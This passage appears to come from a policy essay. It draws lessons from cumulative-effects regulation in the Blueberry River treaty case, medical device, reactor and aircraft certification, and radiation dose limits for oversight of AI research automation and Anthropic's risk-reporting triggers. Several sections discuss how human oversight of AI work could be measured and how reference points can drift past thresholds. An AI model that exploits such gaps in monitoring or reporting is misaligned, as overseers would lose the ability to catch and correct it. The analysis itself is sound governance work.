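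Over the following century the province authorised oil and gas wells, logging, mines, hydroelectric works and farm clearing across the territory. Giltrow, who represented the community in court, writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* (2022) that its members warned the government about the accumulating damage for more than twenty years. Earlier treaty cases had usually concerned a single permit or regulation. Chief Marvin Yahey and his community instead claimed that all the permits together had breached the treaty.

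The province argued that the community had to show it had no meaningful rights left. Justice Burke disagreed. Members were still hunting, often farther from home, and she thought it would be wrong to hold their persistence against them. She asked instead whether development had significantly diminished their ability to hunt, trap and fish as part of their way of life.

Much of the evidence came from maps. A technician used a computer to calculate how much of the claim area, about four million hectares in total, lay within 250 metres of a road, well, logged area or other disturbance, as a share of the whole. He then repeated the calculation for 500 metres.

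| Source of data | Within 250 metres of a disturbance | Within 500 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, data to January 2016 | 73% | 84% |
| Joint dataset, September 2018 | 85% | 91% |

The two rows come from different datasets, and the compilers of the later one preferred overcounting to undercounting, so the difference between the rows does not reliably measure two years' development. The high totals are more credible. Intact forest landscape made up less than 14% of the claim area. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 suggested that people had disturbed between 79% and 93% of the part of the claim area used by one caribou herd. The ministry later set a limit of 35%.

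The province objected that the maps exaggerated the harm, because people can hunt in logged areas and some disturbances are temporary. This is a reasonable criticism of the buffer method, which gives a quiet track the same weight as a gas plant. But the judge also relied on testimony from hunters and trappers, and found that moose, caribou and smaller fur-bearing animals had declined. She noted that the province used much of the data to manage the land and that its own witnesses had called the joint dataset the best available.

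The judge also refused to express the treaty right as a percentage. Chief Yahey had said that his family could no longer peacefully enjoy 80% of its trapline area, and the province inferred that the other 20% was still fine. She replied that deciding whether someone has infringed a right is "not a mathematical exercise".

On 29 June 2021 she declared that the province had breached the treaty by permitting the cumulative damage, and that too little suitable land remained for the community to exercise its rights meaningfully. She also declared that the province could not continue to authorise activities that breached the treaty, and ordered both sides to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects. She suspended the ban for six months to give them time to negotiate. The province did not appeal.

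Her declarations contained no numerical limit, so the parties had to negotiate one. Fasken's *BC agreement with Blueberry River and other nations reopen land to development* (2023) reports that they announced an agreement on 18 January 2023, with a restoration fund of 200 million Canadian dollars. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *BC's changing regulatory landscape*, the agreement also protects more than 650,000 hectares and limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year. Bennett Jones' *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC* says the aim is to cut this disturbance by about half compared with the years before the judgment.

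The BC Energy Regulator's *BRFN IA Industry Technical Workshop*, a presentation for companies, explains how the cap works. The regulator divides the cap into 200 hectares for each of two areas and 350 for the rest of the territory. It counts disturbance when it issues a permit, not when construction starts, so companies cannot stockpile uncounted permits. Half the allowance goes to companies that hold more than 2% of the drilling rights in a zone, in proportion to their holdings. The regulator distributes the other half at its discretion.

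If the cap counts only newly disturbed ground, it measures something slightly different from the evidence in court. A square well site of one hectare, far from any other disturbance, puts about 31 hectares under the site or within 250 metres of it. Using a year's allowance for 750 such sites would affect about 23,000 hectares, while using it for a single square block of 750 hectares would affect just over 1,000. The location of new sites can therefore matter more than their area. The Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) does allow for caps on linear disturbances as well as on area.

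A yearly cap also slows the damage without ending it. In ten years companies could disturb another 7,500 hectares, although restoration may make up for some of that. The regulator says the cap is one of several tools that let development proceed while it prepares a more comprehensive system. The law firm Cassels notes that the agreement provides for yearly reviews and a formal review after three years. *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* says its effectiveness remains to be seen, and adds that Indigenous groups elsewhere in Canada have filed almost identical claims.

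### What an AI assessment would protect

A cumulative assessment of AI research automation would need an equivalent of the caribou herd. There are at least three candidates.

| What to protect | Possible measure | When it counts as damaged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of research | Share of AI-produced work that a qualified person checks, and the share of planted errors they catch | Either share falls below a set minimum | People may approve work they do not understand |
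| Time to respond | Months until the next major gain in capability, compared with months needed to prepare safeguards | Safeguards take longer than the gain | Both figures are forecasts |
| A bound on the pace of progress | Pace compared with a fixed past period | Pace exceeds a set multiple | A fast pace is a cause of harm, not the harm itself |

Suppose a company's staff can carefully check 200 pieces of research work a day, and the company produces 200. Five upgrades then each raise output by 15%, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Output reaches about 402 pieces a day, and staff can check only about half of them. If the company had required staff to check at least 80% of output, it would have fallen below that minimum at the second upgrade, when the share drops to 76%.

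The limit could instead be based on the time needed to respond. If a major gain in capability used to take twelve months and the company needs five months to prepare safeguards for it, the safeguards will be late once research runs at more than 2.4 times its old pace. If each step makes research 15% faster than the one before, the seventh step crosses that limit. A company could defend this limit more easily than a round number such as a doubling, because it follows from the time people need to prepare.

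Of the three, the pace of progress is closest to what Anthropic and OpenAI already use in their thresholds. It resembles disturbed land in *Yahey*, and a company could object, as the province did, that a high figure does not prove harm. The judge's answer would work here too, with reviewers using the pace to measure pressure and then examining oversight and response time for its effects.

A company might respond to a faster pace by having AI systems check more of the work. Nelson calls this kind of measure a coping strategy, because it makes the protected thing more resistant without reducing the pressure on it. Her example is a California scheme that helps households deepen their wells while farms continue to pump out the groundwater. She considers coping measures less reliable than reducing the harm, and AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the systems they check. Before the company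 comes to depend on AI checks, it should decide whether they count as human oversight.

The starting condition may be difficult to establish. Companies can probably reconstruct some of it from old records of who wrote and reviewed their code, but they may never have measured how well people understood the work. Staff members' memories will become less useful as more researchers join who have never worked without AI tools. A company could keep a set of ordinary research tasks and have some staff do them without AI every year, although those staff may gradually lose practice. Anthropic's decision that steady progress does not meet its acceleration test, however fast it is, carries a related risk. People may start to treat a very high pace as normal once it has lasted for a while.

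The sum should include foreseeable models even if nobody can predict their effects exactly. Suppose a company's research already runs at 1.5 times its old pace. The company expects the model it is now training to add 10% to 30%, and the chips it has ordered to run more agents to add 10% to 25%. The combined pace would then be 1.8 to 2.4 times the old one. If the threshold is a doubling, the company should review its plans now, because much of that range is above the threshold. Anthropic already considered future models when it told investors that it had met its threshold. Estimates for models several generations away would be little more than guesses, so a rule could limit the sum to models in training and equipment on order.

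The choice of what to protect also affects whose actions count. A company can assess human oversight of its own research without knowing anything about its rivals. But the time society has to respond depends on what every leading developer does, and the 1978 definition would have counted them all. Only a government or another outside body could collect the necessary information, because the companies keep it secret from one another.

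### Turning an assessment into a decision

A sceptic could object that all this would produce a lot of paperwork and stop nothing. British Columbia's experience before 2021 supports the objection. West Coast Environmental Law (2021), an environmental group that followed the case from the start, describes the province's approach as fragmented, unaccountable, unenforceable and slow.

But similar evidence had more effect once a court could weigh it against an enforceable right. Canada's constitution protects treaty rights, so the judge could tell the province that it must not keep authorising breaches of those rights. Within nineteen months the province had agreed to a numerical cap, which its own policy had never produced because the assessment carried no consequence.

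But enforcing the treaty right was slow. The community spent more than twenty years raising the alarm, and Giltrow counts 160 days in court. By the time of the judgment, 85% of the territory was within 250 metres of a disturbance. If an AI company's pace of research rose by 15% every three months, it would double in fifteen months, well before such a case came to trial.

Nobody has a comparable right to human oversight of AI research. If a company ignores its own voluntary threshold, its neighbours and employees have no treaty to enforce in court. An AI rule would therefore have to state in advance what happens when the total reaches the limit. To avoid the Forest Practices Board's problem of having "no one to tell", it would also have to name a person or body that can refuse the next model or the next thousand agents, even if that step looks small.

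## Comparing a changed product with a fixed reference: medical devices, reactors and aircraft

A regulator who can refuse the next step still has to decide what to compare it with. American regulators of medical devices, nuclear reactors and aircraft have long faced this question, because manufacturers usually modify these products rather than replace them. They fit a smaller battery, test a valve less often or lengthen a fuselage, and after twenty years the product may have little in common with the one the regulator first approved.

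### Medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k). The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. After clearance, the manufacturer can change the device without a new 510(k) unless the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or is a major change in the intended use.

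The manufacturer itself decides whether a changed device needs a new 510(k). FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends comparing the changed device with the version in the most recently cleared 510(k), not with the version now on sale. Once the cumulative effect of all changes since that clearance crosses the threshold for a new submission, the manufacturer should submit one, however small the latest change is.

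Suppose a portable heart monitor runs for ten hours on one charge when the FDA clears it, and a loss of two hours would be significant. The manufacturer then makes four design changes, each of which shortens the battery life by half an hour. No change is significant compared with the previous version, but the fourth version runs for two hours less than the cleared one, so the manufacturer needs a new clearance before it can sell that version.

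If the FDA clears the eight-hour monitor, that version becomes the new comparison point and the count starts again. This is a last-assessed reference, because it moves only after a full assessment, not when the manufacturer puts another version on sale.

The FDA also wants a new 510(k) to describe changes made since the last one that did not need a submission, if they concern things that a first 510(k) for the device would have covered. For example, the new submission should include a reworded warning label, but usually not a different resistor on a circuit board. Manufacturers must document their changes and show the records to FDA investigators on request. When they make several changes at once, they should assess each one separately and then all of them together.

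The weak point is the word "significantly". The FDA admits that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted it differently. In 2011 the FDA drafted an update to its guidance. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), companies claimed that the draft would have increased submissions exponentially, and in 2012 Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing it by law. When the FDA replaced the old guidance in 2017, it said that it did not intend to change its policy significantly, and it said the same in its separate guidance on software changes.

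### Chains of clearances

When a changed product is compared with the last version assessed, the comparison is only as reliable as that assessment. The FDA distinguishes the comparison a manufacturer uses to decide whether to submit from the later comparison with a predicate. That predicate may have reached the market because it resembled an older device, which itself resembled a still older one.

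In the heart monitor example, the FDA might clear the eight-hour version as equivalent to the ten-hour one, then a six-hour version as equivalent to the eight-hour one, and later a four-hour version. A reviewer could object at any stage, but each required comparison would show a loss of two hours rather than the total loss of six.

*Trials of Transvaginal Mesh Devices for Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues, 2017) traced the clearances of 61 surgical mesh devices and found that all of them ultimately relied on claimed equivalence to six devices from 1985 to 1996. Randomised trials appeared a median of five years after clearance. In April 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for transvaginal repair of prolapse, because they had not shown reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

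The study shows that dozens of approvals can depend on a few old ones without anyone having thoroughly tested the newest product. It does not prove that small differences between generations caused the harm, since the early devices may already have been unsuitable for this use.

### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines a limit on each change with a limit on the total. It describes this method in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide covers changes to a reactor's design or operation that need NRC approval, such as testing certain valves less often.

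The plant's owner first builds a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures, human errors and outside events could lead to an accident. The owner estimates how often each accident sequence might occur and adds the results to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of operation. The owner then calculates how much the proposed change would raise this frequency.

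The NRC writes its limits as powers of ten, but they are easier to read as core damage accidents per million reactor years. Its figure of 10^-4 per reactor year then becomes 100.

| Increase from the proposed change | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | The change satisfies the guideline on core damage |
| Less than 1 | The owner need not calculate the total, unless there are signs that it may be considerably above 100 |
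| 1 to 10 | The NRC considers the request only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | The NRC would not normally consider the request |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can take protective action. Meeting the limits does not guarantee approval, because the owner must also show that the plant keeps enough backup protection and safety margin.

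Suppose a reactor has a total of 40 and its owner proposes a series of changes that each add 8. Each increase is between 1 and 10, so the NRC can consider it while the total remains below 100. Seven changes bring the total to 96. The eighth, though no larger than the first, would raise it to 104. Even if the NRC looked only at the total before each change and allowed the eighth, it would have to refuse the ninth. The owner could then ask only for very small increases, unless it first recovered some margin by making the plant safer.

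This works only if the owner's figure of 96 includes the previous changes. The NRC therefore wants the risk model to represent the plant as it currently exists, and asks owners to list separately any changes they have submitted but not yet added to the model. If a request is close to a limit, owners should also describe the combined effect of past changes and the trend in risk.

An owner could try to exploit the exemption for increases below 1 by splitting a change that adds 8 into nine changes that add about 0.89 each, so that it never has to calculate the total. Tracking makes this harder, because the NRC expects to see how the increases accumulate. The NRC also accepts requests that combine several related changes, but the owner may not offset a higher risk from fairly common events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from rare ones, such as earthquakes.

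Owners can use methods other than the guide's, and the guide does not cover changes they may make without the NRC's approval. The calculations depend on uncertain assumptions, and the NRC cannot quantify some influences, such as how well the organisation works. The NRC therefore treats the boundaries as approximate and examines a request more closely when the results are near them.

Even so, the approach solves the problem of small steps, because the fixed reference doesn't have to be the reactor's original condition. The NRC measures each increase in risk from the plant as it is today, but compares the total with a ceiling that doesn't depend on any earlier version of the plant. It derived the ceiling from its 1986 safety goals, which aim to keep the risk from reactors to 0.1% of the other risks people face. An AI company could likewise measure each model against the previous one and still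 limit the total, if it had a quantity as well defined as core damage.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which incorporates the safety regulations that apply to the design. A manufacturer that alters the design can often amend the old certificate instead of applying for a new one. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) noted a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) recalled that approvals of small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original products.

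The rule it introduced in response, 14 CFR 21.101, requires a change and the areas it affects to meet the latest regulations, with several exceptions. FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) describes how they work. A manufacturer may use older regulations if:

- the change is not significant;
- the change does not affect the area in question;
- newer regulations would not materially improve safety; or
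- complying with them would be impractical.

A manufacturer changing an aircraft cannot rely on regulations older than those that already apply to the version it is changing. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost everything again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

When the FAA decides whether a design change is significant, it must consider the change in the context of all previous relevant design changes. Under guidance that the agency has since replaced, changes accumulate from the last time the latest regulations were applied (FAA, 2003), so this too is a last-assessed reference. If a manufacturer raises an aircraft's maximum weight by 8% three times and keeps the old regulations each time, the FAA should treat the third request as part of a 26% increase. If the manufacturer applied the latest regulations at the second request, the third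 counts as only 8%.

Under the aircraft rule, once accumulated changes become significant, the manufacturer has to meet current safety regulations in the affected areas, unless another exception applies. The standard therefore improves when the reference moves. This is a useful difference from the device rule, under which a new 510(k) mainly requires another comparison with an existing device.

The rule can still leave an aircraft with parts that meet regulations from different decades, because the FAA evaluates the proposed change and its effects instead of certifying the whole aircraft again. The FAA automatically classifies minor changes as not significant, so a long series of them would not by itself trigger the latest regulations.

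The Boeing 737 MAX became the best-known test of this system. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in 2017 under an amended version of the same type certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

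The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Different documents covered different pieces, which made the whole hard to assess. The panel recommended that regulators change the rules for derivative aircraft to require that every change be evaluated from the perspective of the whole aircraft.

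Boeing's description of the change also mattered. The House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020 cites minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They preferred to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing also obtained an exception from a newer regulation on cockpit alerts, on the grounds that compliance would be impractical.

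A new type certificate might not have prevented the crashes. Boeing wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and it could have made the same assumption about an entirely new aircraft. But the reviews show that adding up the changes is not enough if assessors look only at the parts on the list. A small software change can become dangerous because of how it interacts with sensors and people elsewhere in the system. An AI model that seems only slightly better than the last one could also become dangerous if it works with new tools and thousands of copies of itself.

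Reform has been slow. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in December 2020, but the FAA did not set up a committee on the changed-product rule until April 2024. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) includes a section on objective criteria for deciding when a change is substantial. In a July 2026 addendum (FAA, 2026), the committee also recommended updating the examples that help manufacturers classify their changes.

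### Anthropic's reporting triggers

Anthropic has to make similar comparisons when it decides which models need a new risk analysis. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of an individual model between reports in two situations.

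Two events require Anthropic to publish a risk analysis. The first is the release of a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is Anthropic's determination that an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish. The period starts at that determination, not when staff start using the model, so a slow internal assessment would delay publication.

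| Decision | What Anthropic compares the model with |
|---|---|
| Whether a regular Risk Report has to cover an internal model | Models in a prior Risk Report |
| Whether a newly released model needs its own analysis between reports | All models whose relevant risks it has analysed in any public document |
| Whether an internal model needs its own analysis between reports | All models whose relevant risks it has analysed in any public document |

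All of these are last-assessed references. A company that releases a series of slightly better models without analysing them cannot justify each one by comparing it with the one before, because the reference remains the best model it has analysed. If three models in a row each improve by 15% on some agreed scale, the third is 52% ahead of the reference, a difference that would be hard to deny is significant.

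A system card counts as a public analysis, and the policy sets no minimum length or depth for an analysis that moves the comparison point. If Anthropic briefly discusses the relevant risks in every system card, each new model needs to be compared only with the models before it. The last-assessed reference becomes a rolling one, and the third model in the example is again only 15% ahead.

Readers would still learn something about every model in that case, and a system card can be very detailed. But Anthropic says it aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards. A less thorough document can therefore change the reference used to determine whether the company must produce another analysis. The policy also says an off-cycle analysis covers, for example, how a model changes prior analyses, which could encourage authors to write only about the latest difference.

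Regular Risk Reports limit this drift. In each one, Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, regardless of how the current model compares with the previous one. It also has to review decisions it made between reports to use certain internal models. Drift can therefore continue for roughly six months before a broader assessment, plus up to 30 days because a report may describe the situation as it was a month before publication. If research speeds up by 15% every three months, it will be 32% faster after six months.

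An internal model may also have to wait for a regular report. The report must include the model if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research, or if it could pose significantly greater risks than models in a prior Risk Report. A system card does not change the baseline for this risk comparison, so the test for inclusion is stronger than the trigger for an off-cycle analysis.

Anthropic seems to have changed these comparisons during 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the February version covered internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. That comparison point would have moved with every release of a more dangerous model, so the current wording is an improvement. The change to the off-cycle trigger may have made it worse. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary, reports that version 3.0 compared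 a new model with those in the prior Risk Report. If the summary is accurate, Anthropic later widened the comparison to include system cards, perhaps in May, when it says it refined its approach to off-cycle updates.

Under an older version of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic scheduled comprehensive assessments after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. If every new model used 1.5 times as much effective compute as the last, the fourth would be due for assessment, because the total increase would be just over fivefold. Version 3.4 has no equivalent number, so the decision depends on what Anthropic considers significant.

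### When the reference should move

Assessors can have good reasons to update a reference. A test that separated strong models from weak ones in 2023 is of little use if every current model gets nearly full marks. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance, partly because they could miss new risks and partly because its most accurate tests changed so often. Aircraft engineers would also learn little from comparing every detail of a modern cockpit with one from 1967.

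Frequent comparison with an old reference can also take a lot of work. Once a product differs from the reference by more than the limit, every further change, however small, requires another full review. Anthropic's earlier schedule called for comprehensive assessments after three months of accumulated improvements, and the company found that this left teams too little time to improve the tests. The FDA's experience in 2011 suggests that companies will also resist a rule if they expect it to multiply their paperwork.

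But a moving reference cannot limit the total improvement, even if every assessor is honest. Assessors could estimate the total by comparing each model with the previous one and multiplying the results, but small errors would compound. If each comparison understated the improvement by 5%, the total after ten comparisons would appear about 40% smaller than it was.

The NRC largely avoids this problem because its fixed reference is a limit on harm. Core damage means the same thing after decades of changes to the plant, so the NRC does not need an old reactor for comparison. Anthropic also uses a fixed reference in one part of its policy. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model could replace a rare expert whom a team would "otherwise" need to recruit, and Anthropic suggests in a footnote imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without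 that date, a company could argue that a new model adds little because the previous model already helped almost as much.

A last-assessed reference is suitable for deciding when to repeat a full review, since it keeps every minor change from triggering one, while a fixed ceiling is better for deciding when stronger safeguards or a halt must begin. The ceiling works only if the quantity it limits keeps the same meaning as tests improve. Core damage meets this condition, and human oversight or response time might.

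The most useful change to Anthropic's triggers would be to limit which documents can move the reference. A system card could still count as a public analysis, but it would move the reference only if it listed all the changes since the last full assessment and estimated their combined effect on the company's research. The FDA already asks manufacturers for a similar list. Anthropic would also have to consider the new model together with the tools, staff and other models it works with, following the approach of the panel that reviewed the 737 MAX.

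## Limits on a running total: radiation dose and air pollution increments

The NRC's ceiling on core damage limits the risk of accidents. The agency also limits the small amounts of radiation that nuclear workers absorb on ordinary days, by requiring employers to add up each worker's doses and keep the total below a fixed amount. American clean air law sets similar limits on total pollution, except that many companies share one allowance. Both systems depend on a quantity that regulators can sensibly add up, and AI research may not have one.

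### How different exposures become one number

A nuclear worker might stand near a source of gamma rays on Monday and breathe in radioactive dust on Thursday. The gamma rays pass through her whole body, while the dust mainly irradiates her lungs. To add the two exposures, radiation specialists convert each into effective dose, which they measure in sieverts (Sv) or thousandths of a sievert (mSv).

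They begin with absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (Gy). They multiply it by a weight for the type of radiation, because alpha particles do far more biological damage than gamma rays for the same energy. They then multiply by a weight for the organ, which reflects its share of the total risk, and add up the results:

effective dose = sum over all organs of (organ weight × radiation weight × absorbed dose)

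Suppose the gamma rays deposit 10 mGy throughout the worker's body and the dust deposits 1 mGy of alpha radiation in her lungs. The radiation weights are 1 for gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles. The organ weights add up to 1 for the whole body, and the lungs account for 0.12. The gamma rays therefore contribute 10 mSv and the dust 2.4 mSv (1 × 20 × 0.12), for a total of 12.4 mSv.

These weights have changed as scientists learned more. The NRC quotes advice from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the independent body that recommends the weights, that employers can add old and new values without recalculating the old ones, but should not mix in values based on anyone else's weights.

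Adding doses from different years requires an assumption about harm. Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small. Fifty doses of 1 mSv then carry the same total risk as a single dose of 50 mSv, so splitting a dose does not reduce the estimated risk.

The running total measures harm only if risk rises roughly in proportion to dose. If doses below 5 mSv were harmless and the body recovered fully between them, the fifty small doses would do no damage. If risk rose with the square of the dose, the single large dose would be fifty times as dangerous as the fifty small ones combined.

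The NRC adopted the linear model in 1991 as a matter of policy, while admitting that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. Some other kinds of harm, such as skin damage, occur only above a threshold dose, so the NRC can set a limit below that threshold.

### The study of nuclear workers

The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) is the largest direct test of the model at low doses. David Richardson and colleagues published its updated results on solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and similar tissues) in the *BMJ* in 2023. They studied 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States whose employers had measured their external radiation doses. By the end of the follow-up, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers.

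The researchers compared death rates among workers with higher and lower total doses. They left out doses from the most recent ten years, because solid cancers take a long time to develop. The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%.

Hardly any worker receives a whole gray. A dose of 100 mGy, which for gamma rays is about 100 mSv, would raise the risk of dying of solid cancer by about 5%. The NRC cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancer, so 100 mSv would add roughly one percentage point to that risk.

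Scientists disagree about how harmful radiation is when people receive the dose slowly. Older risk estimates relied heavily on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, who received their doses almost instantly. Since cells can repair some damage, many experts expected a dose spread over years to do less harm, and the ICRP halves the estimated risk for low doses and dose rates. INWORKS gives little support for halving it. When the researchers looked only at workers with total doses below 100 mGy, the estimated risk per gray about doubled, though it became less certain.

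Critics point out that the study lacks individual smoking histories for most workers and that early dosimeters were less accurate. The researchers checked for both indirectly. Excluding cancers of the lung and its lining, which smoking or asbestos could explain, changed the result only modestly. Workers hired later, whose dose records are better, showed a higher risk per gray. Smoking is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but a small bias could still matter because the effect is only a few per cent.

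Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) notes that two ongoing studies, INWORKS and the American Million Person Study, have so far found a linear association between cumulative dose and some cancers, even at low doses. This evidence is good enough to justify a running total, but it required hundreds of thousands of personal records, many of them decades old.

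### Limits for a year, five years and a lifetime

Radiation authorities use limits over several different periods.

| Limit on effective dose | Period | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mSv | One year | The NRC, for American workers |
| 100 mSv, with no more than 50 mSv in any year | Five years | The ICRP, as an international recommendation |
| 10 mSv times the worker's age | Lifetime so far | The US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, as guidance |
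| 400 mSv | Working life | Germany, in its Radiation Protection Act of 2017 |
| 600 mSv | Career in space | NASA, in its 2022 standard for astronauts |

The NRC chose its annual limit so that a worker's risk of a fatal cancer from radiation would be about the same as the risk of death in other industries. When the ICRP cut its own recommendation to an average of 20 mSv a year, the NRC declined to do the same. In 2012 its commissioners also rejected a staff proposal to prepare the case for a lower limit. The National Council reviewed its advice in 2018 and found no scientific reason to change its figures significantly, except perhaps for the lens of the eye.

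In Germany, once a worker has reached the 400 mSv limit, the authorities can allow up to 10 mSv in each further year if the worker agrees in writing. NASA's limit is the same for all astronauts, whereas its previous limits varied with age and sex.

A worker who receives 19 mSv every year from her eighteenth birthday accumulates 95 mSv over any five years, so she never exceeds the ICRP's limit, and she is far below the American annual limit. But her lifetime total grows by 19 mSv a year, while the cap in the National Council's guidance rises by only 10. At 38 she has received 380 mSv, exactly ten times her age, and from then on she is above the guidance. She would reach the German limit soon after her thirty-ninth birthday.

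A worker who received the full American limit of 50 mSv each year would exceed the lifetime guidance at age 22 and a half. By 65 she would have received 2,350 mSv without ever breaking the annual limit.

The five-year limit misses slow accumulation because old doses drop out of the calculation, even though their risk remains under the linear model. A limit over a short period restricts how quickly the total dose can grow, which is useful if an employer is careless during one busy year, but only a lifetime limit caps the total.

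### How dose records follow a worker

Many nuclear workers are contractors who travel from plant to plant as reactors shut down for refuelling. If a contractor receives 18 mSv at each of three plants in one year, each employer sees a dose well below 50 mSv, although the total is 54 mSv.

American employers must therefore find out what dose a worker has already received in the current year if she is likely to need monitoring. They can use a signed statement or a record from a previous employer. For each quarter in which she may have been exposed but records are missing, the employer has to reduce her allowance for the year by 12.5 mSv, so someone with no records for a whole year of radiation work would have no allowance left.

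The American rules are less strict about older doses. In 2007 the NRC stopped requiring employers to seek a worker's lifetime record, except before certain planned high exposures. It keeps a central database of annual reports from some kinds of employer, including nuclear power plants. Canada's National Dose Registry holds lifetime records for monitored workers. Germany gives each worker a permanent number in a national register, so officials can add up doses from different employers and check the total against the 400 mSv limit.

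### The American proposal of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to keep its dose limits but abolish a duty that has applied below them for about fifty years. Under this duty, usually called ALARA, employers must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". Doses of 10 mSv and 20 mSv are both legal, but if the linear model is right, the smaller is safer, and the employer should aim for it if the cost is reasonable.

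President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. The NRC kept the model because it found no alternative ready to use. It also rejected a dose threshold below which cancer risk would officially be zero. It cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that if a harmless dose exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers.

It objects to ALARA on practical grounds, arguing that employers came to feel obliged to use every available way of reducing doses, however little it achieved, and that inspectors could enforce such a vague duty inconsistently. NRC chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to a rule that drivers must obey a 55 mph speed limit and also drive as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation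 Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the American Nuclear Society had also complained that employers were minimising doses instead of balancing costs and benefits.

The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which employers have more to do as doses rise. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, list the levels for workers:

- above 1 mSv a year, the employer must train the worker in radiation safety;
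- above 5 mSv, it must monitor her dose individually;
- above 50 mSv, it must use a special procedure for higher doses.

The duties at 1 and 5 mSv already exist. For other protective measures, employers could compare the cost with the benefit, for example by valuing each 10 mSv avoided at $5,200. If shielding costs $20,000 and spares ten workers 2 mSv each, it avoids 20 mSv in total, worth $10,400, so the employer could reasonably decide not to install it.

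Opponents expect doses to rise. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR that ALARA gave companies an incentive to maintain practices that protect people and had kept exposures very low. When the Associated Press asked whether doses could rise towards the limits, the NRC replied that it had set those limits well below the levels associated with health effects (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). That answer fits poorly with the linear model, which the NRC has just reaffirmed. Nuclear News reports that the agency also uses the model to estimate that one of its own changes, a higher limit on radioactive emissions, would raise the 70-year risk of fatal cancer from 0.04 to 0.09 per 100 people.

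The complaint about vagueness is fair, and some health physicists who value ALARA share it. But the NRC could have removed much of the vagueness by keeping the duty and stating how much an employer should spend to avoid a given dose. It considered a simple clarification but decided that this would not change old habits. The promised savings are modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that workers could cancel out the savings by asking for higher pay if their doses rose even slightly.

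The proposal also changes the periods over which employers count doses. A worker could receive up to 100 mSv in one year, provided her total for that year and the previous four stayed within 250 mSv. The long-term average limit would still be 50 mSv a year, but she could reach the five-year total sooner. Someone new to the industry could receive 100 mSv in each of her first two years and 50 in the third, for a three-year total of 250 mSv instead of today's ordinary maximum of 150.

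Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, said she did not see how the NRC could justify this without considering lifetime exposure. She noted that the agency has no lifetime limit because it considers one impractical to track. Canada and Germany already keep the necessary records, so the difficulty seems to be mainly administrative.

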